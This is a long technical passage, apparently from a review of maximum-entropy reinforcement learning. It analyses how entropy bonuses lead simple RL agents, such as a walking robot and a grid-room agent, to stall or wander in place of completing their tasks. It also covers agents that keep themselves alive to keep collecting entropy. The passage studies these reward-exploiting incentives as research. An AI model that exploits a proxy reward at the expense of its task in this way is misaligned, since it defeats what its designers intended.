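The splits give the robot a wide base and keep its body low but clear of the ground, so it can move its joints almost at random. When it walks, it has to swing one leg while balancing on the other, and a push at the wrong moment tips it over, so its policy must keep many of its actions within narrow ranges. In *gmgn 0.4.3*, a port of the task to the programming language Rust, the sign of each command sets which way a joint turns and the size sets how hard the motor may push. Random commands therefore drive each joint back and forth, and with the feet planted far apart, the pushes probably mostly cancel out.

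With four action dimensions, the entropy can reach 4 × log 2, or about 2.77, at every step. At a temperature of 1, the entropy bonus would add up to about 4,400 over a full episode, compared with 300 for walking to the end. Stalling loses the robot far fewer points. In the Rust port, the reward for an ordinary step is the robot's forward progress, minus a penalty for tilting its body further and 0.028 for each motor at full power. A robot that stays in place and sends uniformly random commands loses about 0.056 a step, or 90 points an episode.

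However, SAC trained on task rewards that Yu and colleagues had normalised and clipped to between −5 and 5. The clipping does not affect the entropy bonus, because ALF, the software library on which they built their experiments, adds the bonus later, when it computes the critic's loss. The direct penalty for a fall is then at most 5, which is less than the maximum bonus over two steps at a temperature of 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that falls also loses up to 277 in future bonuses, so early in training nearly all of its incentive to stay up can come from the entropy bonus.

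Normalising may also have shrunk the reward for walking. Suppose the program divides rewards by their standard deviation, and the robot falls once every 100 steps, as it might early in training. The falls alone then produce a standard deviation of about 10. A robot that earns 300 points in 1,600 steps averages 0.19 a step, which becomes 0.019 after normalising. Even with only one fall in 1,600 steps, the standard deviation is about 2.5. The large penalty for falling would therefore shrink the reward for forward progress, while the entropy bonus would keep its full size.

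ALF's critic treats timeouts correctly, so the time limit doesn't discourage stalling. ALF also drops the entropy reward at termination. In a code comment, the programmers explain that SAC never trains the policy in the final state, so the policy's entropy there is arbitrary, and a very low value might make the agent "hesitate to terminate the episode".

The task reward alone, without the entropy bonus, could also give a robot some reason to stop. A robot that stands still without using its motors scores zero, while one that walks and then falls gets a penalty of 100. In raw points, with a discount of 0.99 and progress of 0.19 a step, a robot that is going to fall within about 180 steps does better by standing still. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the penalty for falling never changed and the policy was recovering only after the bonus had decayed.

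SACLite and SACZero, the two variants from the chain experiment, keep the penalty for falling and the entropy cost, but neither gives the robot a constant reward for staying up. Under SACLite, a robot that moves at random in the splits receives only the penalty for using its motors, so walking is better as soon as the robot can do it without falling too early. Under SACZero, the splits can bring a reward for a while if the policy is more random there than elsewhere. But as the robot spends more time in the splits, the running average rises to match and the gain disappears. Yu and colleagues recommend either variant over standard SAC, based on results from this task and many others.

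They also trained all three algorithms on the hardcore version of the task, which adds ladders, stumps and pitfalls and allows 2,000 steps. Obstacles make falls more likely, which lowers the value of trying to walk but doesn't change the bonus for staying in place. Under standard SAC, stalling should therefore remain the better policy at lower temperatures than on the easier course. But the penalty for falling also matters more there, so even a robot trained with SACLite or SACZero may have good reason to stop in front of a pit. Stalling on the hardcore course is therefore weaker evidence of an entropy exploit than doing the splits on nearly flat ground.

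### How fast the temperature falls

While the temperature is near 1, the break-even condition from the chain implies that stalling is the best policy for the objective SAC is optimising. A robot that stalls is therefore not failing to learn, and more training or better exploration would only make it stall more reliably. Walking can become the better policy only if the temperature falls.

As a rough calculation, suppose that a walking robot earns 300 points in 1,600 steps and has SAC's usual target entropy, which is −4 for four joints, while a stalled robot acts uniformly at random. Per step, walking earns 0.24 more task reward and stalling earns 6.77 more entropy, so stalling is better at any temperature above 0.036. Dividing the task rewards by 2.5 lowers this threshold to 0.014, and dividing them by 10 lowers it to 0.0036.

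SAC is supposed to find a suitable temperature by itself. In the derivation by Haarnoja and colleagues, the program finds the best policy for the current temperature before it changes the temperature. Their practical algorithm alternates between one small step on the policy and one on the temperature. They acknowledge that the convergence guarantee for such partial steps assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, but they "found this approach to still work in practice". In BipedalWalker, the temperature starts far above the level at which walking is worthwhile, and the robot learns to stall while the temperature is falling.

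A stalled robot that acts nearly at random easily keeps its entropy above the target. This lowers the temperature, which helps end the exploit. Acting even more randomly wouldn't speed this up much, because of how the program takes its steps.

ALF's code stores and adjusts the logarithm of the temperature, log α. The loss is log α multiplied by the difference between the policy's entropy and the target, so each update lowers log α while the entropy is above the target. The file *sac_algorithm.py* in ALF's main repository has the same loss and starts log α at 0 by default, which makes the initial temperature 1. The BipedalWalker runs therefore used the library's default starting value.

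Most programs take these steps with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent typical size. If the gradient keeps the same sign, Adam moves the parameter by about the learning rate at every update, however large the gap is. Yu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0005 and made one update for every 128 environment steps. After N environment steps, the temperature is then about

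$$\alpha \approx \exp\!\left(-0.0005\times\frac{N}{128}\right).$$

By 1.2 million steps, the program has made about 9,400 updates and log α has fallen by about 4.7, which puts the temperature at 0.009.

| Environment steps | Updates | Estimated temperature | Largest bonus per step | Largest discounted future bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.77 | 277 |
| 250,000 | 1,950 | 0.38 | 1.04 | 104 |
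| 500,000 | 3,910 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 39 |
| 750,000 | 5,860 | 0.053 | 0.15 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 7,810 | 0.020 | 0.056 | 5.6 |
| 1,200,000 | 9,380 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 2.6 |

These temperatures are estimates based on the published settings. They assume the Adam optimizer and an entropy that stays above the target throughout. Only a uniformly random policy would collect the full bonus. The estimates are consistent with the observation that the bonus had decayed by the time training reached about 1.2 million steps. The estimated temperature falls below 0.036, the highest of the three thresholds for stalling, at about 850,000 steps, and below 0.0036, the lowest, at about 1.44 million. The robot's actual turning point probably lies in that range, but the range is too wide for a strict test of the explanation.

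If the program adjusted the temperature itself in steps of the same size, the temperature would reach zero after 2,000 updates, or 256,000 environment steps. Because the program adjusts the logarithm of the temperature instead, each tenfold reduction takes about 4,600 updates, or 590,000 steps, no matter how low the temperature already is.

The ratio of updates to environment steps matters even more. Many SAC programs make one update per step, and at the same learning rate the temperature would then fall to 0.01 within about 9,200 steps. The actor and critic would also learn more from each step, so the robot might still learn to stall before the temperature fell, but this phase would end so early that a trainer could easily miss it.

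Most episodes began to run to the time limit only after 1 million steps, which is puzzling because the temperature had already fallen to about a fiftieth of its starting value. Part of the reason must be that the robot first had to learn to stay up, and 1 million steps gave it only 7,800 updates. The rest may be that the critic can keep assigning a high value to survival after the bonus has shrunk.

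### Why the robot is slow to recover

Yu and colleagues observed the delay between the decay of the bonus and the recovery of the policy, but its causes have to be inferred from how SAC works. ALF recomputes the entropy reward at every update from the current policy and temperature, even for steps the robot took when the temperature was 0.3. The delay therefore doesn't come from old bonuses kept in the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which SAC draws the data for each update. If the buffer did keep them, they would distort the critic for as long as the data lasted.

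The critic's own estimates do preserve old bonuses. SAC computes the critic's targets with a second copy of the critic, the target network, which follows the original slowly to keep training stable. By default in *sac_algorithm.py*, the copy moves 5 per cent of the way towards the critic at each update. Let v be the part of the copy's value that comes from future entropy, for a robot that stays up indefinitely, and let b be the current bonus per step. Even if the critic matched its targets perfectly and at once, a single update would change v only to

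$$v + 0.05\,(b + 0.99\,v - v) = 0.9995\,v + 0.05\,b.$$

Once the bonus b has gone, v shrinks by 0.05 per cent per update and needs about 1,400 updates, or 177,000 environment steps, to halve. The temperature itself falls by 0.05 per cent per update, so the critic's estimate never gets a chance to catch up with it. For a uniformly random robot and a critic that starts at zero, the estimate after n updates is about

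$$v \approx 0.139\,n\,e^{-0.0005\,n}.$$

This gives an estimate of 22 at 1 million steps, when the bonus is worth only 5.6, and 12 at 1.2 million, when it is worth 2.6. The estimate drops below 5, the largest direct penalty for a fall after clipping, at about 1.5 million steps, and below 1 shortly before 2 million.

An inflated value that is the same in every upright state doesn't affect the choice between two safe actions. But it makes any action that risks a fall look worse, and a robot can hardly learn to walk without falling. By this estimate, a robot that falls at 1.2 million steps loses up to 12 in imagined future bonuses, on top of the direct penalty. The true figure could be lower, because the robot's actions were probably less random than uniform. But a real critic needs many updates to match its targets, which would make the old values last longer.

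Exploration has also weakened by this time. At a temperature of 0.01, an action is about 150 times as likely as another if the critic's value for it is 0.05 higher. At a temperature of 1, the same difference would hardly matter. SAC's target entropy leaves some randomness, but small movements around the splits rarely produce a stride. To take one, the robot would have to draw its legs together, shift its weight and swing a leg forward over many consecutive steps, with no reward for most of the intermediate postures.

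The robot's recent experience doesn't help much either. An episode in the splits adds 1,600 steps of standing still to the replay buffer, while an attempt to walk that ends in a fall after 100 steps adds only 100. If half of all episodes were such attempts, they would make up about 6 per cent of the new data. And between 1.2 and 2 million steps the program makes only about 6,250 updates, so it has few chances to learn from the attempts that do occur.

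A researcher could measure how much each of these causes contributes by stopping training at 1.2 million steps, replacing the critic with a new one and continuing with the same policy and data. A much faster recovery would suggest that the old critic's values were causing the delay, while an unchanged delay would point to the data or the lack of exploration. ALF can reset its networks periodically, but this option is unsuitable for the test because it also resets the actor and the temperature.

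### Choosing the starting temperature

A lower starting temperature shortens the whole sequence. In a second set of runs on BipedalWalker and its hardcore version, Yu and colleagues started at 0.1 instead of 1. On the same assumptions as before, the temperature reaches 0.01 after about 590,000 steps instead of 1.18 million, and the old bonuses in the critic are a tenth as large at every point. But 0.1 is still above all three estimated thresholds, so stalling would remain the better policy for the first 260,000 to 850,000 steps, depending on how the program scales the task reward.

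Starting with a low temperature weakens exploration. A new critic makes large errors, and a high temperature keeps the actor from responding too strongly to them. If the policy becomes too narrow after a low start, the temperature will rise, but no faster than it falls, so a tenfold increase would take another 590,000 steps.

Raising the temperature's learning rate involves the same compromise. At ten times the rate, the temperature would reach 0.01 after about 118,000 environment steps. The robot would have little time before that to learn to stall, but also little time to explore widely.

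Haarnoja and colleagues reported that automatic adjustment largely removed the need to tune the temperature for each task. BipedalWalker is an exception, because the starting temperature and the speed of its decay determine how long the robot has an incentive to stall, and a good choice depends on the scale of the task reward. The choice is awkward mainly because the temperature controls both how widely the actor explores and how much the critic rewards the robot for staying up. With SACLite, training can start at a temperature of 1 without rewarding the robot for doing the splits.

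## A grid room where the agent wanders instead of reaching the goal

The exploit can also occur without SAC or continuous actions, which both the chain and the walker involved. Choe and Kim (2024), in *Maximum Entropy On-Policy Actor-Critic via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, produced it with PPO in MiniGrid-Empty-8x8, an empty square room that an agent has to cross from one corner to the opposite one. PPO's returns normally exclude entropy, but Choe and Kim added it to the reward at every step.

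The room has 36 squares inside its walls. The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, go forward, and four that do nothing in this room. Choe and Kim changed the turns so that they also move the agent one square in the new direction. This shortens the best route from 11 steps to 10 and creates many routes of that length. The agent gets a task reward only when it reaches the goal. The reward is 1 − 0.9t/256, where t is the number of steps taken and 256 is the limit, so it falls from 0.965 at step 10 to 0.1 at step 256. The agent sees the whole room but not how many steps it has taken.

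### Three temperatures and two failures

Choe and Kim trained ten seeds at each temperature for 4 million frames. In their 2025 conference paper, *Maximum Entropy Softmax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, they report that the resulting episodes averaged 10.03 steps at a temperature of 0.002, 147.58 at 0.003 and 205.59 at 0.004.

At 0.002 the agent takes a shortest route but hardly varies it. There are 252 shortest routes, one for each order of five moves across and five moves down. An agent that chose evenly among them would have a total entropy of log 252, or 5.5, over the episode. The trained agents averaged 0.89, which corresponds to about 2.4 equally likely routes. Choe and Kim count this as a failure because a MaxEnt policy should vary among good routes, though it would satisfy a trainer who only wants the agent to reach the goal.

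At the two higher temperatures, 0.003 and 0.004, the agent wanders. Its total entropy averages 275 and 378 respectively, or about 1.85 per step. The maximum for seven actions is log 7, or 1.95, so the agent is acting almost uniformly at random. It could collect most of this bonus without moving, since choosing evenly among the four idle actions has an entropy of log 4, or 1.39.

### Why the usable range is so narrow

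The task's rules suggest an explanation for the sudden change between 0.002 and 0.003. The figures in it are calculated from those rules, not taken from Choe and Kim's results.

Choe and Kim trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which makes walking directly to the goal better than wandering at all three temperatures, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. A direct walk is worth about 0.88 from the start, while the entropy a uniformly random agent collects is worth at most 0.39, 0.58 and 0.78, respectively. Without discounting, the random agent's entropy over 256 steps would be worth 1.00, 1.49 and 1.99, and a direct walk just under 1.

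Early in training, however, the agent doesn't yet know the direct route. The outcome then depends on whether stepping onto the goal, whenever the agent gets there, is worth more than wandering on. Because the observation doesn't include the time, the critic has to average over early and late arrivals. If arrivals are spread evenly over the episode, the average reward at the goal is about 0.53. This is clearly more than the wandering value of 0.39, slightly less than 0.58 and much less than 0.78, which matches the order of the results. Wandering also reinforces itself, because later arrivals further lower the average reward at the goal. At 0.003, where the two values are close, the average of 147.58 steps may combine seeds that learned the direct route with seeds that didn't.

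If this is right, the grid room differs from the chain at a temperature of 0.2, where staying was the best policy for the objective. In the grid room, an agent can get stuck wandering before it learns the direct route, but it would have no incentive to give up that route if it started with it.

Lowering the temperature stops the agent from wandering but also leaves almost no reward for useful randomness. Variety among the shortest routes is worth at most 5.5 times the temperature, or 0.011 at a temperature of 0.002, so an error of about 1 per cent in the estimated value of the goal can outweigh it. Endless wandering is worth up to 195 times the temperature, so raising the temperature until variety matters soon makes wandering attractive too.

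### A separate estimate with a shorter discount

Choe and Kim's remedy is Entropy Advantage Policy Optimisation (EAPO). It learns the value of future entropy separately from the value of future task reward. The network that estimates task value gets a second output, V_H, which the program trains in the same way but with −log π(a|s) in place of the reward. At each step the program computes

$$\delta_t = -\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) + \gamma_{\mathcal H}V_{\mathcal H}(s_{t+1}) - V_{\mathcal H}(s_t),$$

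where γ_H is a discount factor for entropy alone. From these differences it estimates the entropy advantage of an action, meaning how much more entropy the action brings than the policy's average in that state. It then adds the two advantages,

$$\tilde A = A_{\text{task}} + \alpha A_{\mathcal H},$$

and PPO uses the sum where it would normally use the task advantage. EAPO drops PPO's usual separate entropy term.

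The program also rescales the two value estimates, because the agent receives an entropy bonus at every step but may receive task reward only once an episode. In the grid room, Choe and Kim computed each entropy advantage from a single δ instead of a weighted sum over many future steps. This makes the estimate less noisy, because a single δ includes the randomness of only one sampled action.

The separate discount, γ_H, limits how much an agent can gain by stalling. A bonus of 1 per step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ_H), which is 100 at a discount of 0.99, 10 at 0.9 and 5 at 0.8. At a temperature of 0.004, endless random behaviour in the grid room is worth 0.78, 0.078 and 0.039 at those three discounts. The last two values are below the 0.1 the agent gets for reaching the goal at the last moment.

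Lowering the discount factor for both the task reward and the entropy bonus would not work as well, because it would make distant goals worth less. At 0.9, a goal ten steps away would keep only 39 per cent of its value, against 91 per cent at 0.99. EAPO avoids this by leaving the task reward's discount factor unchanged.

EAPO optimises the full MaxEnt objective when the entropy discount equals the task discount, and keeps only PPO's usual entropy bonus when the entropy discount is zero. Values in between reward an agent for reaching states where it can act randomly, but only over the next few steps.

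The grid-room results show what each part of the method contributes. Each cell gives the average episode length, with the total entropy in brackets.

| Temperature | PPO with entropy in the reward | EAPO, entropy discount 0.99 | EAPO, entropy discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 10.03 (0.89) | 10.15 (4.60) | 10.07 (2.53) |
| 0.003 | 147.58 (275.18) | 10.85 (9.04) | 10.65 (7.04) |
| 0.004 | 205.59 (378.33) | 252.20 (480.44) | 11.84 (12.15) |

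Separate estimation alone fixes the near-deterministic behaviour at 0.002 and the wandering at 0.003. At 0.004 it fails, and the agent needs the lower discount to reach the goal. But at 0.002, the agent varies its route less with the lower discount than with a discount of 0.99.

These agents averaged 252.20 steps, so close to the limit that they must have almost never reached the goal, even though their entropy per step was 98 per cent of the maximum. A uniformly random agent makes about 110 moves in 256 steps, so in a room of 36 squares it should often reach the goal by chance. The trained agents therefore probably learned to avoid it. Avoiding the goal reduces entropy only slightly, because the agent has to rule out an action only when it is next to the goal.

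### Sixteen games

An experiment in a bare room can show that a remedy prevents wandering, but not that an entropy reward is useful. Choe and Kim tested its usefulness on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with procedurally generated levels. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game and tested them on 100 new ones, with ten seeds and the same settings for every game. The task discount was 0.995, so a constant reward that continues forever has a total value of 200 times the reward at each step. The best version of EAPO used an entropy discount of 0.8, which lowers that total to 5 times for entropy.

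This version reached an average normalised test score of 0.54, against 0.42 for the better of two PPO baselines with an ordinary entropy cost. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, ±0.06 and ±0.07, just overlap. The improvement was uneven across games:

| Game | Effect of a longer episode | EAPO, temperature 0.02 | EAPO, temperature 0.005 | Best PPO baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | Survival raises the score | 19.89 | 17.88 | 12.84 |
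| Climber | The agent can explore indefinitely without progress | 7.43 | 8.00 | 6.78 |

In BigFish the entropy reward and the task both favour staying alive, and the higher temperature does better. In Climber they conflict, the gain is much smaller, and the lower temperature has the higher average. This would fit with some of the incentive to stall remaining even with a short discount, although the confidence intervals for the two temperatures overlap. Choe and Kim chose EAPO's settings using BigFish, Climber and Dodgeball, so the results on those three games may somewhat overstate its performance. But one of the largest gains, 9.00 against 4.16, came in Plunder, which they did not use for tuning.

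A more direct test compared entropy discounts of 0.9 and 0.99 on four games, with five seeds each. The lower discount clearly improved scores in Climber and Dodgeball, where an agent can move around without earning anything, and preserved them in BigFish and BossFight, where even good play takes a long time. This comparison is better evidence about the exploit than the overall score is, because both sets of agents received an entropy reward and differed only in how far ahead they counted it.

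Choe and Kim also tested SD-SAC, a version of SAC for discrete actions, which averaged only 0.11. It did reasonably well in BigFish, with 15.80, but scored 2.60 in Climber and 1.35 in Plunder. Choe and Kim attribute this pattern to reward inflation. The scores are consistent with that explanation, but SD-SAC was also unstable in training, so the exploit may explain only part of the low scores.

### Walking robots and a locked door

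EAPO's gains were modest in four MuJoCo tasks, in which simulated bodies have to move forward. Choe and Kim divided each continuous control into discrete levels and added EAPO to both PPO and TRPO, an older method that limits how far each update can change the policy. EAPO matched or beat the ordinary versions and did better than simply adding entropy to the reward. But Choe and Kim tuned EAPO's settings for each task, with entropy discounts ranging from 0.9 to 0.999. They tried only three entropy weights for the PPO baseline, so they had more chances to find a good configuration for EAPO. They concluded that EAPO may be less efficient in continuing tasks.

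They later adapted the method to such tasks in *Average-Reward Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Underactuated Double Pendulum Tasks* (Choe, Choi and Kim, 2024), replacing discounting with long-run averages and subtracting the average entropy from the entropy at each step. In simulation, their controller swung up and balanced two kinds of double pendulum, scoring 0.633 and 0.659 against 0.504 and 0.536 for the best baselines. Those baselines were conventional controllers rather than learning algorithms without an entropy reward, so we can't tell from these scores what the entropy contributed.

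DoorKey, another MiniGrid task, tests exploration because the agent must get through a locked door before it can receive any reward. EAPO solved it with all ten seeds within 5 million frames, while PPO succeeded with three. Both methods were very sensitive to settings they share, and in 2024 Choe and Kim called the evidence for better exploration inconclusive. In the conference paper, they suggest that EAPO may underestimate the entropy of routes it has already taken and so favour new ones.

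The temperature in DoorKey was only 0.00001, so it is surprising that entropy had any effect. One possible reason is that the program rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size. Before the agent first reaches the goal, there is no task reward, so rescaling could magnify even a tiny entropy advantage. This would help the agent explore early on, and the entropy reward would become negligible once the agent started earning task reward.

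### Keep the entropy reward or remove it?

Choe and Kim accept Yu and colleagues' account of the problem and cite it as the motivation for their own work, but they propose a different solution. Yu and colleagues recommend removing or recentring the entropy reward, although they say they are not calling the MaxEnt objective unnecessary. Choe and Kim "draw a positive conclusion for the use of entropy rewards", provided that the trainer controls their reach.

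The two sets of experiments conflict less than the recommendations do. Yu and colleagues compared SAC's full entropy reward with no entropy reward, mostly in continuous control. The Procgen experiments compared an entropy reward worth at most 5 or 10 steps with PPO's entropy cost. A long-range entropy reward can hurt while a short-range one helps, and the four-game comparison of discounts supports this.

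Later evidence from discrete actions favours removing the entropy reward, at least for SAC. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani, 2025) removed entropy from the critic of a discrete SAC but kept it in the actor, and also kept the automatic temperature. This greatly improved performance across 20 Atari games, with five seeds each. The modified version also outperformed SD-SAC, so SD-SAC's weak scores on Procgen are poor evidence that EAPO is better than simply removing the entropy reward.

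The PPO comparison on Procgen is stronger evidence for keeping the entropy reward, because PPO already has an entropy cost and no entropy reward. But besides adding that reward, EAPO changes how the program estimates and scales entropy. Running EAPO with entropy discounts of zero and 0.8, and everything else fixed, would separate these effects. If the two versions scored the same, the Procgen gains would come from better estimation, and a trainer could remove the entropy reward without losing them.

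## Agents whose only reward is entropy

In the chain, the walker and the grid room, the entropy reward gave an agent a reason to keep its episode going, and that reason competed with a task. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that have the entropy reward but no task. Under its maximum occupancy principle (MOP), an agent gets no reward for food, progress or balance. It acts to keep its future as varied as possible, and it eats or balances only because a starved or fallen agent can do nothing more.

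### The objective and its two weights

At each step, a MOP agent receives −α log π(a|s) − β log p(s′|s, a), where p is the probability that the environment responds to action a by moving to state s′. An unlikely action with an unlikely outcome therefore earns the most. Averaged over actions and outcomes, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(A\mid s_t) + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\right)\right].$$

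The first entropy is the policy's, as in SAC. The second measures how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has chosen its action, so it is zero in a deterministic world. The best policy depends only on the ratio of the two weights, β/α.

Most of the simulations use α = 1 and β = 0, which makes the objective the same as in MaxEnt RL with zero task reward everywhere. The temperature α then multiplies every value equally, so it doesn't affect the best policy. Unlike the agent in SimpleChain, a MOP agent has no step penalty that could outweigh the bonus, so its incentive to survive is the same at any temperature.

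Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive the logarithm from a few requirements. The gain from a transition should depend only on its probability, vary smoothly with it and be larger for rarer transitions. The gain from a two-step path should be the sum of the gains from its steps. Because probabilities multiply along a path, only a multiple of −log p meets these requirements. This justifies entropy as the measure of how much of its possible future an agent occupies. Whether animals maximise that quantity is a separate, empirical question.

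### Why an ending is worth zero

In an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave, the only action is to stay. The agent takes that action with probability 1, and log 1 is zero, so the agent earns no entropy reward at this step or any later one. Entropy is never negative when the set of actions is finite, so every other state is worth at least zero, and more if the agent still has choices ahead of it.

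When β is zero and the world is deterministic, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(γV(s′)/α). Suppose one action leads to death and another to a state worth 10, with α = 1 and γ = 0.99. The agent is then about 20,000 times as likely to choose the second. An agent that could move at random forever with nine actions would be in a state worth 220, so it would almost never choose to enter an absorbing state.

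A fixed reward for each step survived kept SAC in the chain. Here that reward is the intended goal, and the only difference is that it equals the logarithm of the number of actions available in the current state, so it is larger on open floor than beside a wall. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also simulated an agent without this reward, leaving only the penalty for departing from a uniform policy. The highest value this agent could achieve was zero in every state, alive or dead, so it acted uniformly at random everywhere and died very quickly.

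State values are guaranteed to be at least zero only when actions are discrete. The entropy of a continuous action distribution can be negative, so a MOP robot with a narrow enough action range would prefer to fall over.

### Eating in order to keep moving

One simulation uses a grid of four rooms, each five squares by five, with food in one corner of every room. The agent can step in eight directions or stay where it is. It uses one unit of energy per step, can store up to 100 units, and dies when it has none left. In episodes of 50,000 steps where each visit to the food gave 10 units of energy, the MOP agent moved through all four rooms. When its energy fell to 5, it headed for the food with little or no variation.

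This switch increases the agent's objective because the agent gives up a few steps of randomness to gain many more. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that wanders for five steps and then starves collects at most about 11 in entropy, while one that reaches the food can collect up to 220.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the MOP agent with an agent that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. To vary this survival agent's behaviour, they made it choose a random action 45 per cent of the time, which still let it live as long as the MOP agent. It nevertheless spent most of its time near one food source. This may be partly a product of the design, because the agent also received a tiny extra reward for reaching food, to break ties between equally safe policies. A third agent, which always moved at random, died before it had seen much of the rooms.

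In another grid, a mouse maximises its action entropy while a cat chases it. The mouse has a home that the cat cannot enter, but the only food is outside, in a part of the arena divided by an obstacle. The mouse often drew the cat towards it and then ran around the obstacle, leaving the food unguarded. It ran clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas a survival agent with the same average lifetime made about 90 per cent of its circuits clockwise. The mouse ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy, but risked being caught to reach the food when it was close to starving.

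### Balancing and walking

Cart-pole is a standard control task in which a cart has to keep a hinged pole from falling. In Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' version, the agent enters an absorbing state if the pole tilts more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches either end of its track. The MOP agent kept the pole up but swung it constantly from side to side, which they describe as dancing. The survival agent held the pole close to upright, the position furthest from failure. Its range of movement stayed narrow even when the researchers added enough random actions to match its average lifetime to the MOP agent's.

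The comparison is useful because both agents survive equally long. The survival agent takes random actions equally often everywhere, including near the 36-degree limit, where a wrong push is fatal. The MOP agent varies its actions mostly where it can still correct a mistake, so it gets more variety from the same lifespan.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot using SAC with all task rewards set to zero. An episode ended if the robot's torso touched the ground or rose too high. The robot learned to stay up and walk around, sometimes jumping and spinning. The survival agent stayed much closer to its starting point and often hardly moved. In a second version, the robot could starve, and it went straight to a food source before wandering off again. Both kinds of agent usually reached the food, but the MOP agents got there faster. The researchers left one of the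 five survival agents out of this comparison because it often failed to reach the food.

Unlike the walker that did the splits, this robot moved around a great deal, although entropy was its only reward. Their different bodies probably explain much of this. A four-legged robot can move its legs in many ways without falling, and many of those movements carry it across the floor.

### What the second weight adds

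A positive β rewards the agent for being in places where it cannot predict what will happen. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that every action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring square. Agents spent more time in that room when β was larger and less when the discount factor was closer to one, because a higher discount factor made them give more weight to the danger of being unable to reach food.

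In another simulation, an agent shared an arena with a pet that moved at random, and the agent could use a lever to open or close a fence that confined the pet. With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time. With β = 1, it was open almost all the time, because a free pet has more places to go, which makes the next state harder to predict. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. But the agent would open the fence for any object that moved at random, for the same reason that it is drawn to a noisy room.

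### Why the same behaviour is not a failure

An agent hacks its reward when it gives up true reward to increase a proxy. An agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle (MOP) cannot do this, because entropy is its whole objective and it has no task return to give up. Wandering through four rooms for its entire lifetime is what its designers intended.

One experiment shows how much this judgement depends on the chosen goal. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put an ordinary MaxEnt agent in the four rooms, with a reward of 1 for being at a food source, and varied the temperature. At low temperatures it ate as often as it could. At high temperatures it ate rarely and behaved almost exactly like a MOP agent. Someone who wanted the agent to collect food would call this a loss of task return caused by the entropy bonus. The MOP agent loses nothing by eating just as rarely, because food is only a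 means of staying alive. When the researchers gave the MOP agent a smaller energy store, it ate more often.

Even without a task reward, designers influence what the agent does by choosing where its life or episode ends. The cart-pole agent balances the pole because its designers chose to end its life when the pole tilts to 36 degrees. If all five actions had remained available after the pole fell, the agent would have had no reason to keep it up. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues likewise explain that absorbing states specify what a MOP agent should not do. In SimpleChain, the designers ended the episode at the point they wanted the agent to reach, so the same objective would keep a MOP agent from ever ending the episode.

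### The case from animal behaviour

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose the principle to explain why animals behave so variably. An agent that only maximises reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, so its behaviour should become predictable once it has finished learning. A MOP agent should keep varying its behaviour as long as doing so does not endanger it.

They point to mice that still sometimes choose at random in simple two-choice tasks after long training, and to animals whose foraging paths resemble random walks even in familiar places. Adult male birds that have mastered their song vary it more when singing alone than when courting a female. The birdsong example fits especially well because the birds vary their song less when precision matters.

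This evidence counts against the idea that animals settle on a fixed reward-maximising routine, but it doesn't favour MOP over other explanations. A MaxEnt agent with a task reward also stays random after learning. An animal may keep sampling alternatives because food sources change, and a bird singing alone may be practising. A more specific test would be whether animals give up easily available food to keep their behaviour varied, as the MOP agent does when it has a large energy store.

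### Is survival built in?

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that MOP agents avoid death only because the simulations give a dead agent one action, and so no entropy. In a physically realistic model, Kiefer writes, dying would break down the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, producing a state of much higher entropy. Death "ought to be *attractive*" to a MOP agent unless the agent already distinguishes itself from its environment. On this view, MOP maximises entropy under the hidden constraint that an agent with a repertoire of actions continues to exist.

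The objection is strongest when β is positive. Suppose α and β are both 1, and a living agent has nine actions in an otherwise deterministic world. It can earn at most log 9, or 2.20, per step. If its remains drifted at random among ten equally likely states at every step, it would earn log 10, or 2.30, after death, so it would do better to die. With β = 0, as in most of the simulations, disorder in the environment earns nothing, so the agent would no longer gain by dying. Kiefer's point still holds in a weaker form, because counting only the entropy of actions assumes that there is an agent to act.

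As in adversarial imitation learning, whether the agent prefers to continue or stop depends on a value that the programmers may not have realized they were choosing.

Kiefer also defends active inference, a rival theory in which agents seek the observations they prefer and try to reduce their uncertainty about the world. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had argued that the best policy under this theory is deterministic, and their active inference agents varied their movements far less than the MOP agents did. Kiefer replies that a fuller version of the theory also maximises the entropy of the agent's policies. He adds that the simulated agents could see everything, so they had no uncertainty to reduce.

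### Agents with uncertain beliefs

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends MOP to agents that cannot see everything. The agent moves in a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each source fills and empties at random, and the agent can tell whether a source holds food only by standing on it. When it is not there, it keeps a belief, the probability that the source is full, and updates it as time passes. These beliefs are part of the agent's state, and the agent maximises action entropy as before.

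The agent could store 30 units of energy. When it had more than about 15, it explored widely and often switched between the two food sources. Below that, its policy narrowed and it headed for food. A deterministic active inference agent settled beside one source, where it could both eat and resolve its uncertainty.

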